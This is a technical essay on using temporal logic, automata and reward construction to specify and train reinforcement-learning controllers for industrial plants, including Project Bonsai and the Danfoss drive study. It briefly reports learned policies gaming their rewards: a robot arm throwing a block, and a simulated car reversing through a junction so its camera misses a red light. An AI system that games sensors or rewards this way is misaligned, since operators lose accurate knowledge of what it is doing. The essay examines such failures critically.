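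The hardest requirements to capture are those that nobody wrote down. The tank's specification does not mention the pump, so a policy may switch the pump on and off every minute and wear it out within months. Microsoft's *Simple Tank VP Link model*, a published exercise in controlling a tank by reinforcement learning, has a similar gap. According to its text, the controller should bring the level to any set point between 5 and 95 per cent without overflowing the tank or letting it run empty. Its code includes goals for approaching the set point and avoiding overflow, but none for keeping the tank from running empty.

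The omission may be harmless while the controller follows its set point closely. But the sample trains only on set points between 20 and 80 per cent, so the controller has the least training at the low levels where running dry is a danger. A reader can find both gaps in a minute by comparing the text with the code, but not by looking only at the training score.

### Project Bonsai

The tank exercise was written for Project Bonsai, the most ambitious attempt so far to let plant engineers state goals instead of rewards. Bonsai began as a start-up whose investors in 2017 included ABB and Siemens, two large makers of automation equipment, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Acquires AI Startup* (2018). Microsoft bought the company in June 2018 and later opened the service in public preview. Users described their task in Bonsai's programming language, Inkling, and connected a simulator.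 The service then picked a learning algorithm for them, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Project Bonsai, an AI development platform for industrial systems*.

Bonsai's engineers knew from experience how rewards go wrong. *Teaching intelligence*, a Microsoft white paper by Anderson, describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack one block on another but kept folding in on itself. A researcher rewarded it for keeping the block far from its shoulder and penalised it heavily for bringing the block close. The arm learned to pull the block in despite the penalty and then throw it. The researcher had wanted to keep the wrist away from the shoulder, and a reward based on the wrist fixed the problem.

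A temporal logic formula would not have prevented this mistake, because "eventually the block is far from the shoulder" is also true if the block flies across the room. Temporal logic removes the trade-off between penalty and reward, but the system will still learn the wrong behaviour if the engineer measures something other than what the task requires.

Zhao and Campos, both at Microsoft, added goals to Inkling because they considered the reward function a major obstacle for most users. They also thought LTL was too hard for people who are expert in a process but not in logic. A goal consists of a quantity, a range and one of five operators. The software translates it into a formula in a temporal logic for finite runs, extended with an operator Gₖ that requires a condition to hold for k steps, usually the rest of the training episode.

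| Operator | What the user is told it means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach | Get into the range as fast as possible | F(in range) |
| drive | Get into the range fast and stay there as much as possible | Gₖ F(in range) |
| avoid | Keep out of the range | Gₖ not(in range) |
| minimize | Make the value as low as possible | Gₖ F(value below bound) |
| maximize | Make the value as high as possible | Gₖ F(value above bound) |

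The formulas require less than their descriptions suggest. F(in range) is satisfied however late the quantity comes into range. When k covers the rest of the episode, Gₖ F(in range) is true as long as the quantity is in range on the last step, for the reason given above for GF. A tank that spends 74 minutes far from its set point and reaches it in the 75th satisfies the formula for "drive". The software encourages speed, staying in range and continually lowering a cost through the reward it builds on top of the formula. A proof that a controller meets the formula would therefore not cover most of what the user asked for.

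To build that reward, the software turns the formula into an automaton and scores every step by its robustness, so the learning program gets feedback throughout the episode (a "dense" reward). An earlier method by Li and colleagues ended the episode as soon as the task was complete. Zhao and Campos let it continue, so that a policy can keep lowering a cost that is already below its bound. They also had to limit the reward for each step to between -2 and 2, make it rise twice as steeply inside the target range as outside, and add a large penalty for ending an episode in failure, because a policy might otherwise fail early to avoid further negative rewards. Users no longer had to choose such numbers because Microsoft had already chosen them.

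The paper names five test problems and reports results for four:

- The ball-balancing robot brought its ball to within 5 millimetres of the centre of the plate.
- A controller for the simulated tank brought the level to its set point without overflowing.
- A factory model kept the cost per product below a set maximum without exceeding the available resources.
- In a chemical reactor that can overheat out of control, a policy brought the concentration close to its target while keeping the temperature under its limit.

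Two further tests used "minimize". On the reactor, the goal allowed a distance of up to 0.25 from the target concentration, and training kept reducing the distance past that point, to 0.08. In the ball test, the policy met the goal in full after 90,000 interactions, and the ball's distance from the centre kept shrinking afterwards.

These results show that the generated reward can train a policy on problems of moderate size. The claim that goals are easier to write is less well supported, because Zhao and Campos report no trial with plant engineers and no comparison with a hand-written reward. Their main measure, the goal satisfaction rate, is also generous. For an "avoid" goal, it is the share of the episode spent outside the forbidden range, so a 75-minute episode with one minute of overflow can score 0.99. They also define a stricter success rate, which counts only episodes that meet every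 goal, but their graphs of the four problems plot the goal satisfaction rate.

Bonsai had industrial users. In late 2020 Microsoft and the consultancy Neal Analytics built a controller for the extruder that makes Cheetos at a PepsiCo research plant. Operators there used to check a few pieces by hand at intervals and adjust the machine. Microsoft's *More perfect Cheetos* describes a camera system that monitored the product almost continuously, while the controller either recommended adjustments or made them itself. The controller had trained on a simulator that ran a day of production in 30 seconds. PepsiCo planned to move it from the research plant to a production plant.

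Anderson describes two more customers. SCG, a petrochemical company, cut the time to calibrate its reactor simulation from six months to two weeks. Sberbank, a Russian bank, used a robot arm to lift heavy bags of coins out of carts, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. All these figures come from Microsoft, and none of the accounts mentions whether the customer used the goal operators or an ordinary reward.

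Microsoft then closed the service. In February 2023, *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) relayed press reports that the company had cut an industrial team known internally as Project Bonsai. An unnamed source had told CoinDesk that Microsoft preferred projects that would earn money sooner. Microsoft replied that it remained committed to the field and that customer support would not change. By October, *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023) reported that Bonsai had shut down. Greener suggests that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had drawn attention away from Bonsai, but this is an inference, and the official statement in the article concerns a sister project, Airsim.

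These reports don't blame the technology, so the closure is weak evidence against stating goals in place of rewards. It does show the risk of keeping requirements only in a supplier's own language. A plant that had written its limits in Inkling would have had to translate them for whatever replaced Bonsai, and would have lost the behaviour that came from Microsoft's reward. Keeping a separate copy in STL would at least have preserved the plant's limits and deadlines.

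### Learning a formula by asking questions

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that works out an LTLf formula by showing the user short runs and asking whether each is acceptable. The user only has to recognise a broken rule, which the facility managers in the Trane buildings could do even though they could not list the rules in advance.

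The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It finds a run on which its current best guess and another formula on the list disagree, and uses that run as its next query. Any answer rules out at least one of the two. The program stops when it can no longer distinguish any remaining formula from its guess.

Their example is a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The target is

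G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

where ¬ means "not". The user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects a run in which both happen on the same step, the very case that caught out the tank's first formula. Later the program asks about two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the guess that any later delivery is enough. The program found the target after 16 such questions. Without a hint from the user that every pickup needs a delivery, it took 20.

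Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found the right formula every time, in one case from among 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when the runs had to be possible in a particular simulated environment. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. The program could recover from wrong hints if it used them only to choose which rival to consider next, but it could settle on the wrong formula if it used them to exclude candidates.

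The user in these tests was a program that knew the target and never made a mistake, as a tired operator might. Since each answer permanently removes every formula that disagrees with it, one wrong answer can remove the right formula. The targets were also small, with at most seven symbols, and their size was known to within one. The tank's 30-step delivery rule has 94 symbols when written out in LTLf and two when it uses the timer described earlier. Engineers who want to use this method on a plant should therefore probably put their deadlines into timers first.

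Restricting the questions to possible runs saves effort but leaves some differences between formulas untested. Only one request can wait at the tank, so no possible run can distinguish a formula that lets one delivery serve two waiting customers from one that does not. The program might choose either, and the choice would matter if the plant later accepted overlapping requests.

The user can also test the finished formula statistically. If the user's judgement matches the formula on all P fresh runs, then with confidence 1 − δ the two disagree on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such runs. For 95 per cent confidence and at most 1 per cent disagreement, the test needs 300 runs. The dangerous situations in a plant may all lie within the remaining 1 per cent, so engineers would want to add runs containing them by hand.

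The questions in Roy and Huang's program are useful even without the software. Operators can check from a printed log whether anything happened that should not have, anything required is missing, events came in the wrong order, a task was left unfinished, or something happened too often or too rarely. The last check would have revealed the pump that switches every minute.

### Translation and automatic refinement

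Engineers can also ask a language model to translate their text into temporal logic. Roy and Huang suggest this for turning users' hints into formulas, but they assumed that the translations were right and did not measure how often they are. The danger is a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Suppose the supervisor's sentence had been "keep the level between 1 and 9 while serving every request within 30 minutes". One translation is the two-part formula for the tank. Another is

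G(request → (1 ≤ level ≤ 9) U[0,30] delivered)

which limits the level only while a customer is waiting. A tank that overflows on a night without orders violates the two-part formula and satisfies this one. Both are defensible readings of the sentence, so a high score on a set of standard translations would be little comfort to the plant.

Users can choose between the readings without knowing any logic if they are shown a run on which the readings differ. According to Roy and Huang, Gavran and colleagues did this for robot tasks with a program that proposed formulas from one example run and a description in ordinary language, then asked users about behaviour that distinguished the formulas. However, the program's short list might not include the right formula, and asking more questions would not recover it.

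Automatic refinement is for formulas that are correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program for tasks that consist of reaching some states while staying within others. A single delivery from the tank is one such task: first reach a level of at least 7, then deliver, and keep the level between 1 and 9 throughout.

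AutoSpec first trains a policy. Where a stage of the task succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, it examines the recorded runs and tries four repairs in order:

1. It narrows the target to the part that the policy actually reached, and adds states that led to trouble to the forbidden region.
2. It inserts an intermediate goal.
3. It removes starting states from which the policy failed.
4. It looks for another route to the target.

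AutoSpec keeps the first repair that lifts the success rate above the threshold, then trains again. In one example, a robot crosses nine rooms through a middle region that contains an inescapable trap. The original formula allows the robot to enter the region anywhere. AutoSpec locates the trap from the failed runs and excludes it from the region. Ambadkar and colleagues report that such repairs let two existing learning algorithms learn tasks that they could not learn from the original formulas.

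They also prove that any run satisfying the refined formula satisfies the original, so a repair cannot drop a requirement. A repair could still be too strict, since a formula that no run can satisfy would pass the same test, and only the measured success rate rules that out. Refinement also cannot be relied on to add requirements the engineers left out. If the original formula has no lower limit on the tank's level, the refined formula does not need one either.

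## Building the plant model and connecting the formula to sensors

Software that proves a controller satisfies a formula checks a model of the plant, not the plant itself. If the model leaves out a second inlet on the real tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof that the level stays at or below 9 is mathematically valid. Errors can also come from the labelling function, which turns sensor readings into statements such as "delivered". If those statements are wrong, even a perfect model is little help.

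### Choosing a model

| Model | What engineers need to build it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Equations or a trained network, and plant data to calibrate them | Training, and statistical tests over many runs |
| Timed automata | The logic and delays of every component | Proof that an order of events or a deadline holds in every run of the model |
| MDP estimated from data | Many observations of each action in each state | Calculation of the satisfaction probability, with a margin for error |
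| Bounds on the plant's behaviour | Largest and smallest flows, delays and so on | A shield for safety requirements |

A simulator computes the plant's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers can run it millions of times but usually cannot list everything it might do, so they can use it for tests but not for proofs. Much of the effort goes into calibration. Before it used Project Bonsai, the petrochemical company SCG took six months to calibrate a simulator for one reactor.

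Timed automata describe each component as a few states, such as "valve open" and "valve closed", with clocks that limit how long it stays in each. A program called a model checker explores every possible run of these automata together, so it can prove that a shutdown always finishes on time if the delays in the model are right.

Estimating an MDP from the logs a plant already keeps may save modelling work, but it can require a lot of data. To estimate one transition probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, engineers may need about 9,600 observations of that action in that state. The tank has 11 levels, with or without a waiting request, and two actions, which makes 44 combinations. At one step per minute, collecting the data would take nearly ten months if the plant visited every combination equally often. In practice it would take longer, because operators would not hold the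 tank at level 10 with the pump on just to collect data.

Errors in the probabilities also accumulate. If the model's next state differs from the plant's with probability at most ε at each step, their satisfaction probabilities over N steps can differ by up to Nε. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, a calculated probability of 0.98 guarantees only 0.88 on the plant. With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and guarantees nothing. The real difference is usually smaller because some errors cancel out, but engineers can't assume this in a proof.

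### Dividing continuous quantities into cells

The level of a real tank varies continuously, so engineers build a finite model by dividing the range into cells and treating all levels within a cell as one state. Suppose each cell is one unit wide, the pump adds 0.4 units per step, and customers draw between 0 and 0.3. After one step with the pump on, a tank that started at 5.1 is still in the cell from 5 to 6, while a tank that started at 5.8 may have moved to the next cell, even though the model represents both starting levels as the same state.

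Engineers can give the move an average probability, but the right average depends on how the water reached that cell, which an MDP state doesn't record. It is safer to allow both outcomes in the model without assigning them probabilities. Every run of the real tank is then also a run of the model, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the tank.

Cells 1 unit wide restrict the pump more than safety requires. The pump can safely run at any level up to 8.6, because one step adds at most 0.4. But the cell from 8 to 9 also contains levels above 8.6, so the proof requires the pump to be off throughout that cell, and the plant loses 0.6 units of usable storage. Reducing the cell width to 0.1 recovers this storage but multiplies the number of cells by ten. With five quantities instead of one, the same reduction in each would multiply the number of cells by 100,000.

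Liveness proofs can fail for a different reason. With the pump on, the real level rises by at least 0.1 per step and leaves any cell within ten steps. But in the model it can stay in the same cell forever, so the software cannot prove that the level eventually reaches 7. Engineers have to add the ten-step limit to the model themselves.

### When sensors mislabel the plant

In a simulator the labels are exact, because they are computed from the true level. On the plant they come from a gauge, a flow meter or a classifier of camera images. Small error rates add up over a long run, just as small violation risks do. If one label is wrong with probability 0.1 per cent at each step, independently of other steps, the probability of at least one wrong label in 1,000 steps is about 63 per cent. With five such labels it is over 99 per cent.

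One wrong label can have a lasting effect because it changes the automaton's state. A false "delivered" label closes the request, so the formula no longer requires the controller to serve that customer. A false reading of 10 moves the automaton into a "violated" state, and no later reading can move it out.

Engineers can protect labels based on measured quantities by adding a margin. If the gauge is accurate to within 0.2 units, they can set "level ≤ 9" to true only when the reading is at most 8.8, so the label is never wrongly true while the gauge stays within its tolerance. Events have no such margin, and even an accurate sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot looking for a coffee machine that occupies 2 of 108 squares. Its sensor is right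 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the machine is there. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot has found the machine is only 65 per cent, because the many empty squares produce about half as many false alarms as there are true detections. If the tank completes a delivery on one step in 100, an equally accurate sensor would be right about half the times it fired.

The 63 per cent figure also assumes that errors are independent, but sensor faults tend to last. If the same average error rate came from faults that each lasted 100 steps, only about 1 per cent of 1,000-step runs would contain a wrong label. In most of those runs, however, the label would be wrong for up to 100 steps in a row.

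### Tracking the task with unreliable labels

A reward machine is an automaton with a reward attached to each transition. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares three ways of tracking progress through one when labels are uncertain.

The simplest tracker treats every label as correct. In one test, a simulated car with only a forward-facing camera had to fetch a package without running a red light. The policy learned to reverse through the junction so that the camera could not see the light. The light was red less than half the time, so the tracker estimated that no violation had occurred. This failure matters for plants because training can steer a policy towards whatever the sensors miss. If the tank's gauge reads low during fast filling, a policy may learn to fill fast.

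The second tracker keeps a probability for each state of the automaton and updates it at every step, treating each label as new evidence. It handled the traffic light correctly but failed with a cleaning robot. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of having been done before the robot arrived. The tracker counted that chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside the kitchen it put the probability that a given chore was done at 98 per cent, and the robot never went in. A tank controller that repeatedly used one doubtful flow-meter reading would become confident that a delivery had occurred in the same way.

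The third tracker is a neural network that estimates the automaton's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings share the same error. It avoided both failures, and its policies did about as well as policies with perfect labels in all four test environments. But Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 episodes in each of the three larger environments, with the true task state recorded at every step. A plant would have to produce such records for each new formula, and they might contain very few examples of the transitions that matter most.

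In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured how small rates of labelling error affected a simulated robot that had to visit six coloured objects in a prescribed order on an 8 × 8 grid. When they flipped each label with probability 0.5, 2 or 5 per cent, a tracker that treated every label as correct misidentified the robot's progress through the task in 15, 46 or 75 per cent of episodes respectively. At the 2 per cent error rate, policies that relied on this tracker completed the task 55 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for policies with a better tracker.

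The better tracker also keeps probabilities, but it uses each label's known error rates and facts about which events are possible. For example, a drawer cannot open while it is locked, so a reading of "open" from a locked drawer is probably a mistake. Many such facts hold in a plant. The tank level cannot go from 3 to 9 in one step, and a delivery cannot finish if the outlet valve never opened.

The method still depends on reasonably accurate labels. In a simulated robot task, a general vision-language model labelled whether a window was fully open with only 59 per cent accuracy. With these labels, one learning algorithm closed and locked a drawer and window in 53 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent with correct labels. A different algorithm reached 92 per cent with the same labels, so the choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the accuracy of the labels.

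Sensor errors cause the most trouble in long tasks. Parac, Nodari and colleagues studied the harder problem of learning the automaton itself from noisy records, using sensors whose detections were right 80 per cent of the time. Their robot learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because error-free records of the whole task became too rare. With the figures in the coffee example, a sensor would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for even 80 per cent of its detections to be correct.

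All these results are success rates in simulated tasks. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to model the sensor errors, so that the proof covers a controller that acts on readings instead of true levels.

### The Danfoss drive

*Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (Hasrat, Kang and Graulund, 2025) combines timed automata and reinforcement learning to study a drive made by Danfoss, where Graulund works. A drive is the electronic unit between a power supply and an electric motor. This drive's Safe Torque Off function cuts power to the motor so that it cannot move unexpectedly.

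Two independent channels carry out this function. In each, a pulse generator turns direct current into a pulsing signal, and a processing stage turns the signal back into direct current, which holds a switch closed. The switch feeds a power stage that keeps the motor running. When the input disappears, the switches open and the motor stops. A diagnostic block monitors both channels, opens both switches if it finds a fault, and alerts the operator.

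To reach its target safety integrity level, a grade defined in safety standards, the drive needs a safe failure fraction of at least 90 per cent:

safe failure fraction = (S + DD) / (S + DD + DU)

S stands for safe failures, DD for dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and DU for those they miss. Hasrat and colleagues set S to zero, which leaves the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostic block detects.

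They modelled each kind of block as a timed automaton and added others for the user interface and for faults. Their tool, Uppaal Stratego, combines a model checker with reinforcement learning. They put twelve queries to the model checker:

- Five asked whether one condition always leads to another, for example whether the motor always stops after the diagnostic block starts a shutdown.
- Five asked whether the model could reach a forbidden combination, such as a Safe Torque Off request while the motor was still on. The tool answered "invalid" each time, meaning that it could not.
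- Two concerned timing, with limits of 28 milliseconds for the motor to stop and 30 milliseconds for Safe Torque Off to take effect.

All twelve queries gave the results the engineers wanted. However, the full model was too large to check, so they halted it after 100 simulated minutes. For the learning stage, they removed that limit, changed which transitions the learner controlled and added random weights. They do not report repeating the queries on the altered model. The only effect they describe for a fault is that it increases a counter. If a fault has no other effect in the model, the proof that the motor stops applies only to working switches, not to one stuck closed.

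The learning stage ran for 10,000 simulated minutes, with one inspection per minute. At each inspection the model created a fault with probability one half, then set a variable to 1 if the diagnostic block detected the fault and 0 if it did not. When the model set this variable at random, the block detected 185 faults and missed 196, a detection rate of 48.5 per cent. The learner then chose the value instead, and the block detected 290 faults and missed 29, a rate of 90.9 per cent.

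A fault in every second inspection means about 30 an hour, far too many for a drive that could be sold. This rules out any conclusion about failures per hour, but it matters less for the fraction of faults detected, which does not depend directly on how often faults occur. The assumption that faults occur equally often in the pulse generator, processing stage and switch could affect the fraction more, if the real diagnostics find some of these faults more easily than others. Half of 10,000 inspections should produce about 5,000 faults, but the two runs contain 381 and 319, and the paper does not explain the difference.

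The learner's control over detection is a much bigger problem. In a physical drive, the diagnostics detect a fault if it changes a signal they measure, and no policy can choose to detect it. The learner's objective was also to get the percentage of faults detected as close as possible to 90, so detecting every fault would have been as bad as detecting 80 per cent. This probably explains why it still missed about one fault in eleven.

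The 90.9 per cent is therefore not evidence about the physical drive. The twelve queries are better evidence because they test shutdown logic that the real product shares, though only for 100 minutes and with the delays the engineers assumed. To improve the design, the learner would need choices that engineers really have, such as how often to test each block or where to set an alarm threshold. Engineers would have to measure the probability of detection under each choice in bench tests, by breaking components on purpose.

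### Checking the model against the plant

The easiest way to check the model is to replay plant logs. Engineers feed the recorded pump commands and customer draws into the model and compare the levels it predicts with the recorded ones. If the model only sets bounds, a single recorded step outside them proves it wrong, provided sensor error has been ruled out.

Logs cover only the situations the old controller created, and a learned policy may create others. In the Darmstadt heating trial, the simulator matched the real network's temperature shortfall under the old rules but predicted only about a quarter of the shortfall under the learned policy. The policy was 18 per cent cheaper than the rules in simulation but 4 per cent more expensive in reality. Three days of operation are a poor guide to the loss other plants should expect, but replaying the old controller's logs could easily have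 missed the problem.

Disturbance tests cover some of the missing situations. With the tank well inside its limits, engineers can run the pump when it would normally be off, or open a drain for a minute, and compare the response with the model's prediction. They can also vary the model's parameters. If changing the simulated pump rate by 10 per cent cuts the satisfaction probability from 0.98 to 0.7, the policy needs a more accurate model than engineers can build for most plants.

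Once the policy is running, engineers can compare the observed violation rate with the rate the simulator predicts. If the simulator predicts one violation per 1,000 hours, they should expect about three in 3,000 hours. Eight or more would be strong evidence against the model, because that would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if the predicted rate were right and violations were independent. Dangerous violations should be too rare for this comparison, so engineers can count milder events, such as the level passing 8.5.

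Labels need their own check, where a person compares a sample of them with what really happened. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 sampled steps with no mistakes. For a rare event such as "delivered", engineers should check steps with and without a delivery separately, because a sensor that never fired would still give the correct label on nearly every step.

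## Turning the formula into a reward and training on it

With a formula, a simulator and a labelling function in place, engineers can start training. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton.
2. The training program updates the automaton after every step of the simulator, and gives the policy both the plant's state and the automaton's state. Together these form the product.
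3. The program pays a reward when the automaton makes one of its accepting transitions, which mark progress on the task.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the reward.

Existing software handles the translation. The program only needs the current pair of states, so it never has to write out the whole product. The third step is difficult because the obvious reward, 1 for every accepting transition, can train the wrong policy. Researchers have proposed several replacements, each with a theorem, but most of these theorems depend on a number that the engineer doesn't know.

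### The automaton for the tank

For G(request → F delivered), the automaton needs two states, Idle and Waiting.

| State | What happens on this step | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No request, or a request and a delivery together | Idle | Yes |
| Idle | A request but no delivery | Waiting | No |
| Waiting | A delivery | Idle | Yes |
| Waiting | No delivery | Waiting | No |

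This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if accepting transitions occur infinitely often. If the controller never responds to a request, the automaton stays in Waiting, makes no more accepting transitions, and rejects the run.

The automaton reproduces any mistake in the formula. In the third row, a delivery for an old order moves the automaton to Idle even if a new request arrives on the same step. With the corrected formula, it stays in Waiting on that step.

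To include the level limits, the translation adds a third state, Violated. Any step with the level outside 1 to 9 leads to that state, which has no exit and no accepting transitions. The tank has 22 states (11 levels, with or without a waiting request), so the product has at most 66.

A 30-step deadline increases the automaton to 32 states, because Waiting splits into 30 states, one for each number of steps waited so far. A missed deadline leads to Violated, and every transition that stays out of Violated is accepting. The agent therefore receives a reward for each step without a violation.

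A deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each step has only one possible outcome, cannot express some formulas. One example is FG(4 ≤ level ≤ 6), which requires the level to eventually settle between 4 and 6 and stay there. Nobody can tell from the run so far whether the level has settled for good. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula because it gives the policy an extra action, "commit", which the policy can take at any step. Before the policy commits, no transition is accepting. Afterwards, every step with the level between 4 and 6 is accepting, and a single step outside that range leads to a dead end. The automaton is called "limit-deterministic" because each of its steps has only one possible outcome after the policy commits.

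### Why rewards from Rabin pairs can fail

In their 2014 method, Sadigh and colleagues used a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the good transitions occur infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. Rabin automata can express every LTL formula without a "commit" action. To get a reward, Sadigh and colleagues chose one pair and gave a positive reward for its good transitions and a negative reward for its bad ones.

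Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a task for which no choice of pair works. A machine on a grid of four cells must come to rest in one of two good cells and never enter the bad one. From the start, the action "go" leads to one good cell or the other, say with equal probability. The best policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds. But each good cell belongs to a different pair, so a reward built from one pair gives reward for resting in only one of them. If the machine lands in the other cell, it has to go again to earn the reward, and this leads to the bad cell half the time. Training on this reward produces a policy that succeeds with probability 2/3.

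The example refutes Sadigh and colleagues' theorem about tasks that some policy can satisfy with certainty. A Büchi condition avoids this problem because it has no pairs to choose between.

### Two ways to reward the wrong policy

Even with a Büchi automaton, a reward of 1 per accepting transition can favour the wrong policy, because satisfaction depends on whether accepting transitions continue forever, not on how frequent they are. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, in half of its runs, makes one on every step and in the other half makes none. The first policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5, so the learner ends up with the second policy.

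Discounting causes a separate error, described by Jothimurugan and colleagues, in which the learner prefers a quick gamble to a slow but certain route. Suppose the tank's pump has tripped and the controller can restart it in two ways. A fast restart works on the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise locks the pump out permanently. A slow restart takes one step to begin, then finishes with probability ε = 0.005 on each step, so it takes about 200 steps on average but is certain to work eventually. The fast restart therefore satisfies the formula "F running" with probability 0.5, and the slow restart satisfies it with probability 1.

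If the program pays 1 for every step after a successful restart, the discounted values are

fast: 0.5γ / (1 − γ)

slow: γ²ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

| Discount factor γ | Fast restart | Slow restart | The learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 32.8 | Fast (wrong) |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 832.4 | Slow (right) |

The slow restart has the higher value only if ε is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0010 at γ = 0.999. The pump's ε is 0.005, so the slow restart has the higher value at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.99. To choose γ safely, the engineer would have to know ε, but this kind of learning was supposed to remove the need to know transition probabilities.

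When γ is extremely close to 1, learning becomes slow and often unstable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. In the simplest algorithms, each pass over the states multiplies the worst error by γ. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 230 passes at γ = 0.99, 2,300 at 0.999 and 2.3 million at 0.999999. The differences between actions also become small relative to the total value. If the program gives a reward of 1 per step, a one-step delay lowers the total by about a thousandth at γ = 0.999, and a neural network may not be accurate enough to detect it.

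### Rewards with a proof behind them

Hahn and colleagues turn the endless task into one of reaching a target state, which they add to the product. At every accepting transition, the run jumps to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the target. A run with endless accepting transitions is certain to reach it eventually, while a run that makes only k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 50, that probability is 0.39 at ζ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at ζ = 0.9999.

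They prove that, once ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the satisfaction probability. Suppose a policy can make an average of up to 1,000 accepting transitions before it is settled whether the formula will be satisfied, and the best policy's satisfaction probability is 0.01 higher than the next best's. Their proof shows that it is then enough for 1 − ζ to be below 0.00001. The engineer knows neither the number of transitions nor the gap between policies. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory.

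In practice ζ can matter even then. One of their test models offers two routes. The first passes through many accepting transitions but ends in a region with none, so it always fails. The second has none along the way but leads to a region where accepting transitions keep occurring forever. At low values of ζ, the learner rated the two routes equally and picked one at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At higher values it picked the correct route. A model checker confirmed the satisfaction probability the learner found on all 21 of their models, which had between 3 and 122 states.

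The 2019 method by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues uses two discount factors. In accepting states, the reward is 1 − β and the discount factor is β. In all other states, the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1 than β is, so time between accepting states barely reduces the return. As β and γ approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − β, the expected return of any policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

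With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the policy that makes an accepting transition every ten steps scores about 0.92 and the one that gambles scores 0.5, so the ranking is now correct. The slow restart scores 0.98 and the fast one scores 0.50. But with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the slow restart scores 0.33 and the fast one still scores 0.50. The second discount factor corrects the preference for frequent accepting transitions, but γ must still be above the same unknown threshold.

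Logically constrained learning, the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, also combines a limit-deterministic automaton with discounted rewards. Eventual discounting applies the discount only to positive rewards, so waiting does not reduce the return. The restarts are then worth 50 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and the slow one has the higher value for any ε. However, a policy that makes 200 accepting transitions and then fails still receives 87 per cent of the return of one that never fails. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, conclude that such translations generally preserve the best policy only with a suitable discount factor, and that choosing this factor requires knowing the plant's transition probabilities.

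Their own translation has no such parameter. It starts from a Rabin automaton but does not require choosing a pair in advance. It uses the undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite run, and a reward machine that records every transition seen so far. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the run stays in a loop of states that, according to this record, satisfies the formula if repeated forever, and stops giving it if the policy leaves the loop. A run that settles in such a loop has an average reward of 1 however rarely accepting transitions occur in it, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

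The drawback is the memory this requires. If each of the tank's 66 product states has two actions, and each action has two possible results, there are 264 transitions, and the machine may need a different state for each of the 2²⁶⁴ possible sets of transitions observed so far. A much smaller machine is enough if engineers know exactly which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities. Bounds on the plant's behaviour are not enough for this, because they usually include some transitions that never occur.

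Le and colleagues also prove that a learner can find an optimal policy in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. With probability 1, every policy after some round is optimal, but the theorem gives no way to tell when that round has been reached. No algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of steps fixed in advance.

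Kazemi and colleagues also use average reward but keep the machine small by restricting the formulas and the plants. Their method covers formulas that stay true whatever finite beginning is added to a run that satisfies them, such as GF and FG formulas. This excludes the level limits. Strictly, it also excludes the delivery formula, because a request added to the start of a run with no deliveries would never be served. If requests never stop arriving, the delivery formula is equivalent to GF delivered, which the method covers. The plant must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes plants that can be permanently damaged.

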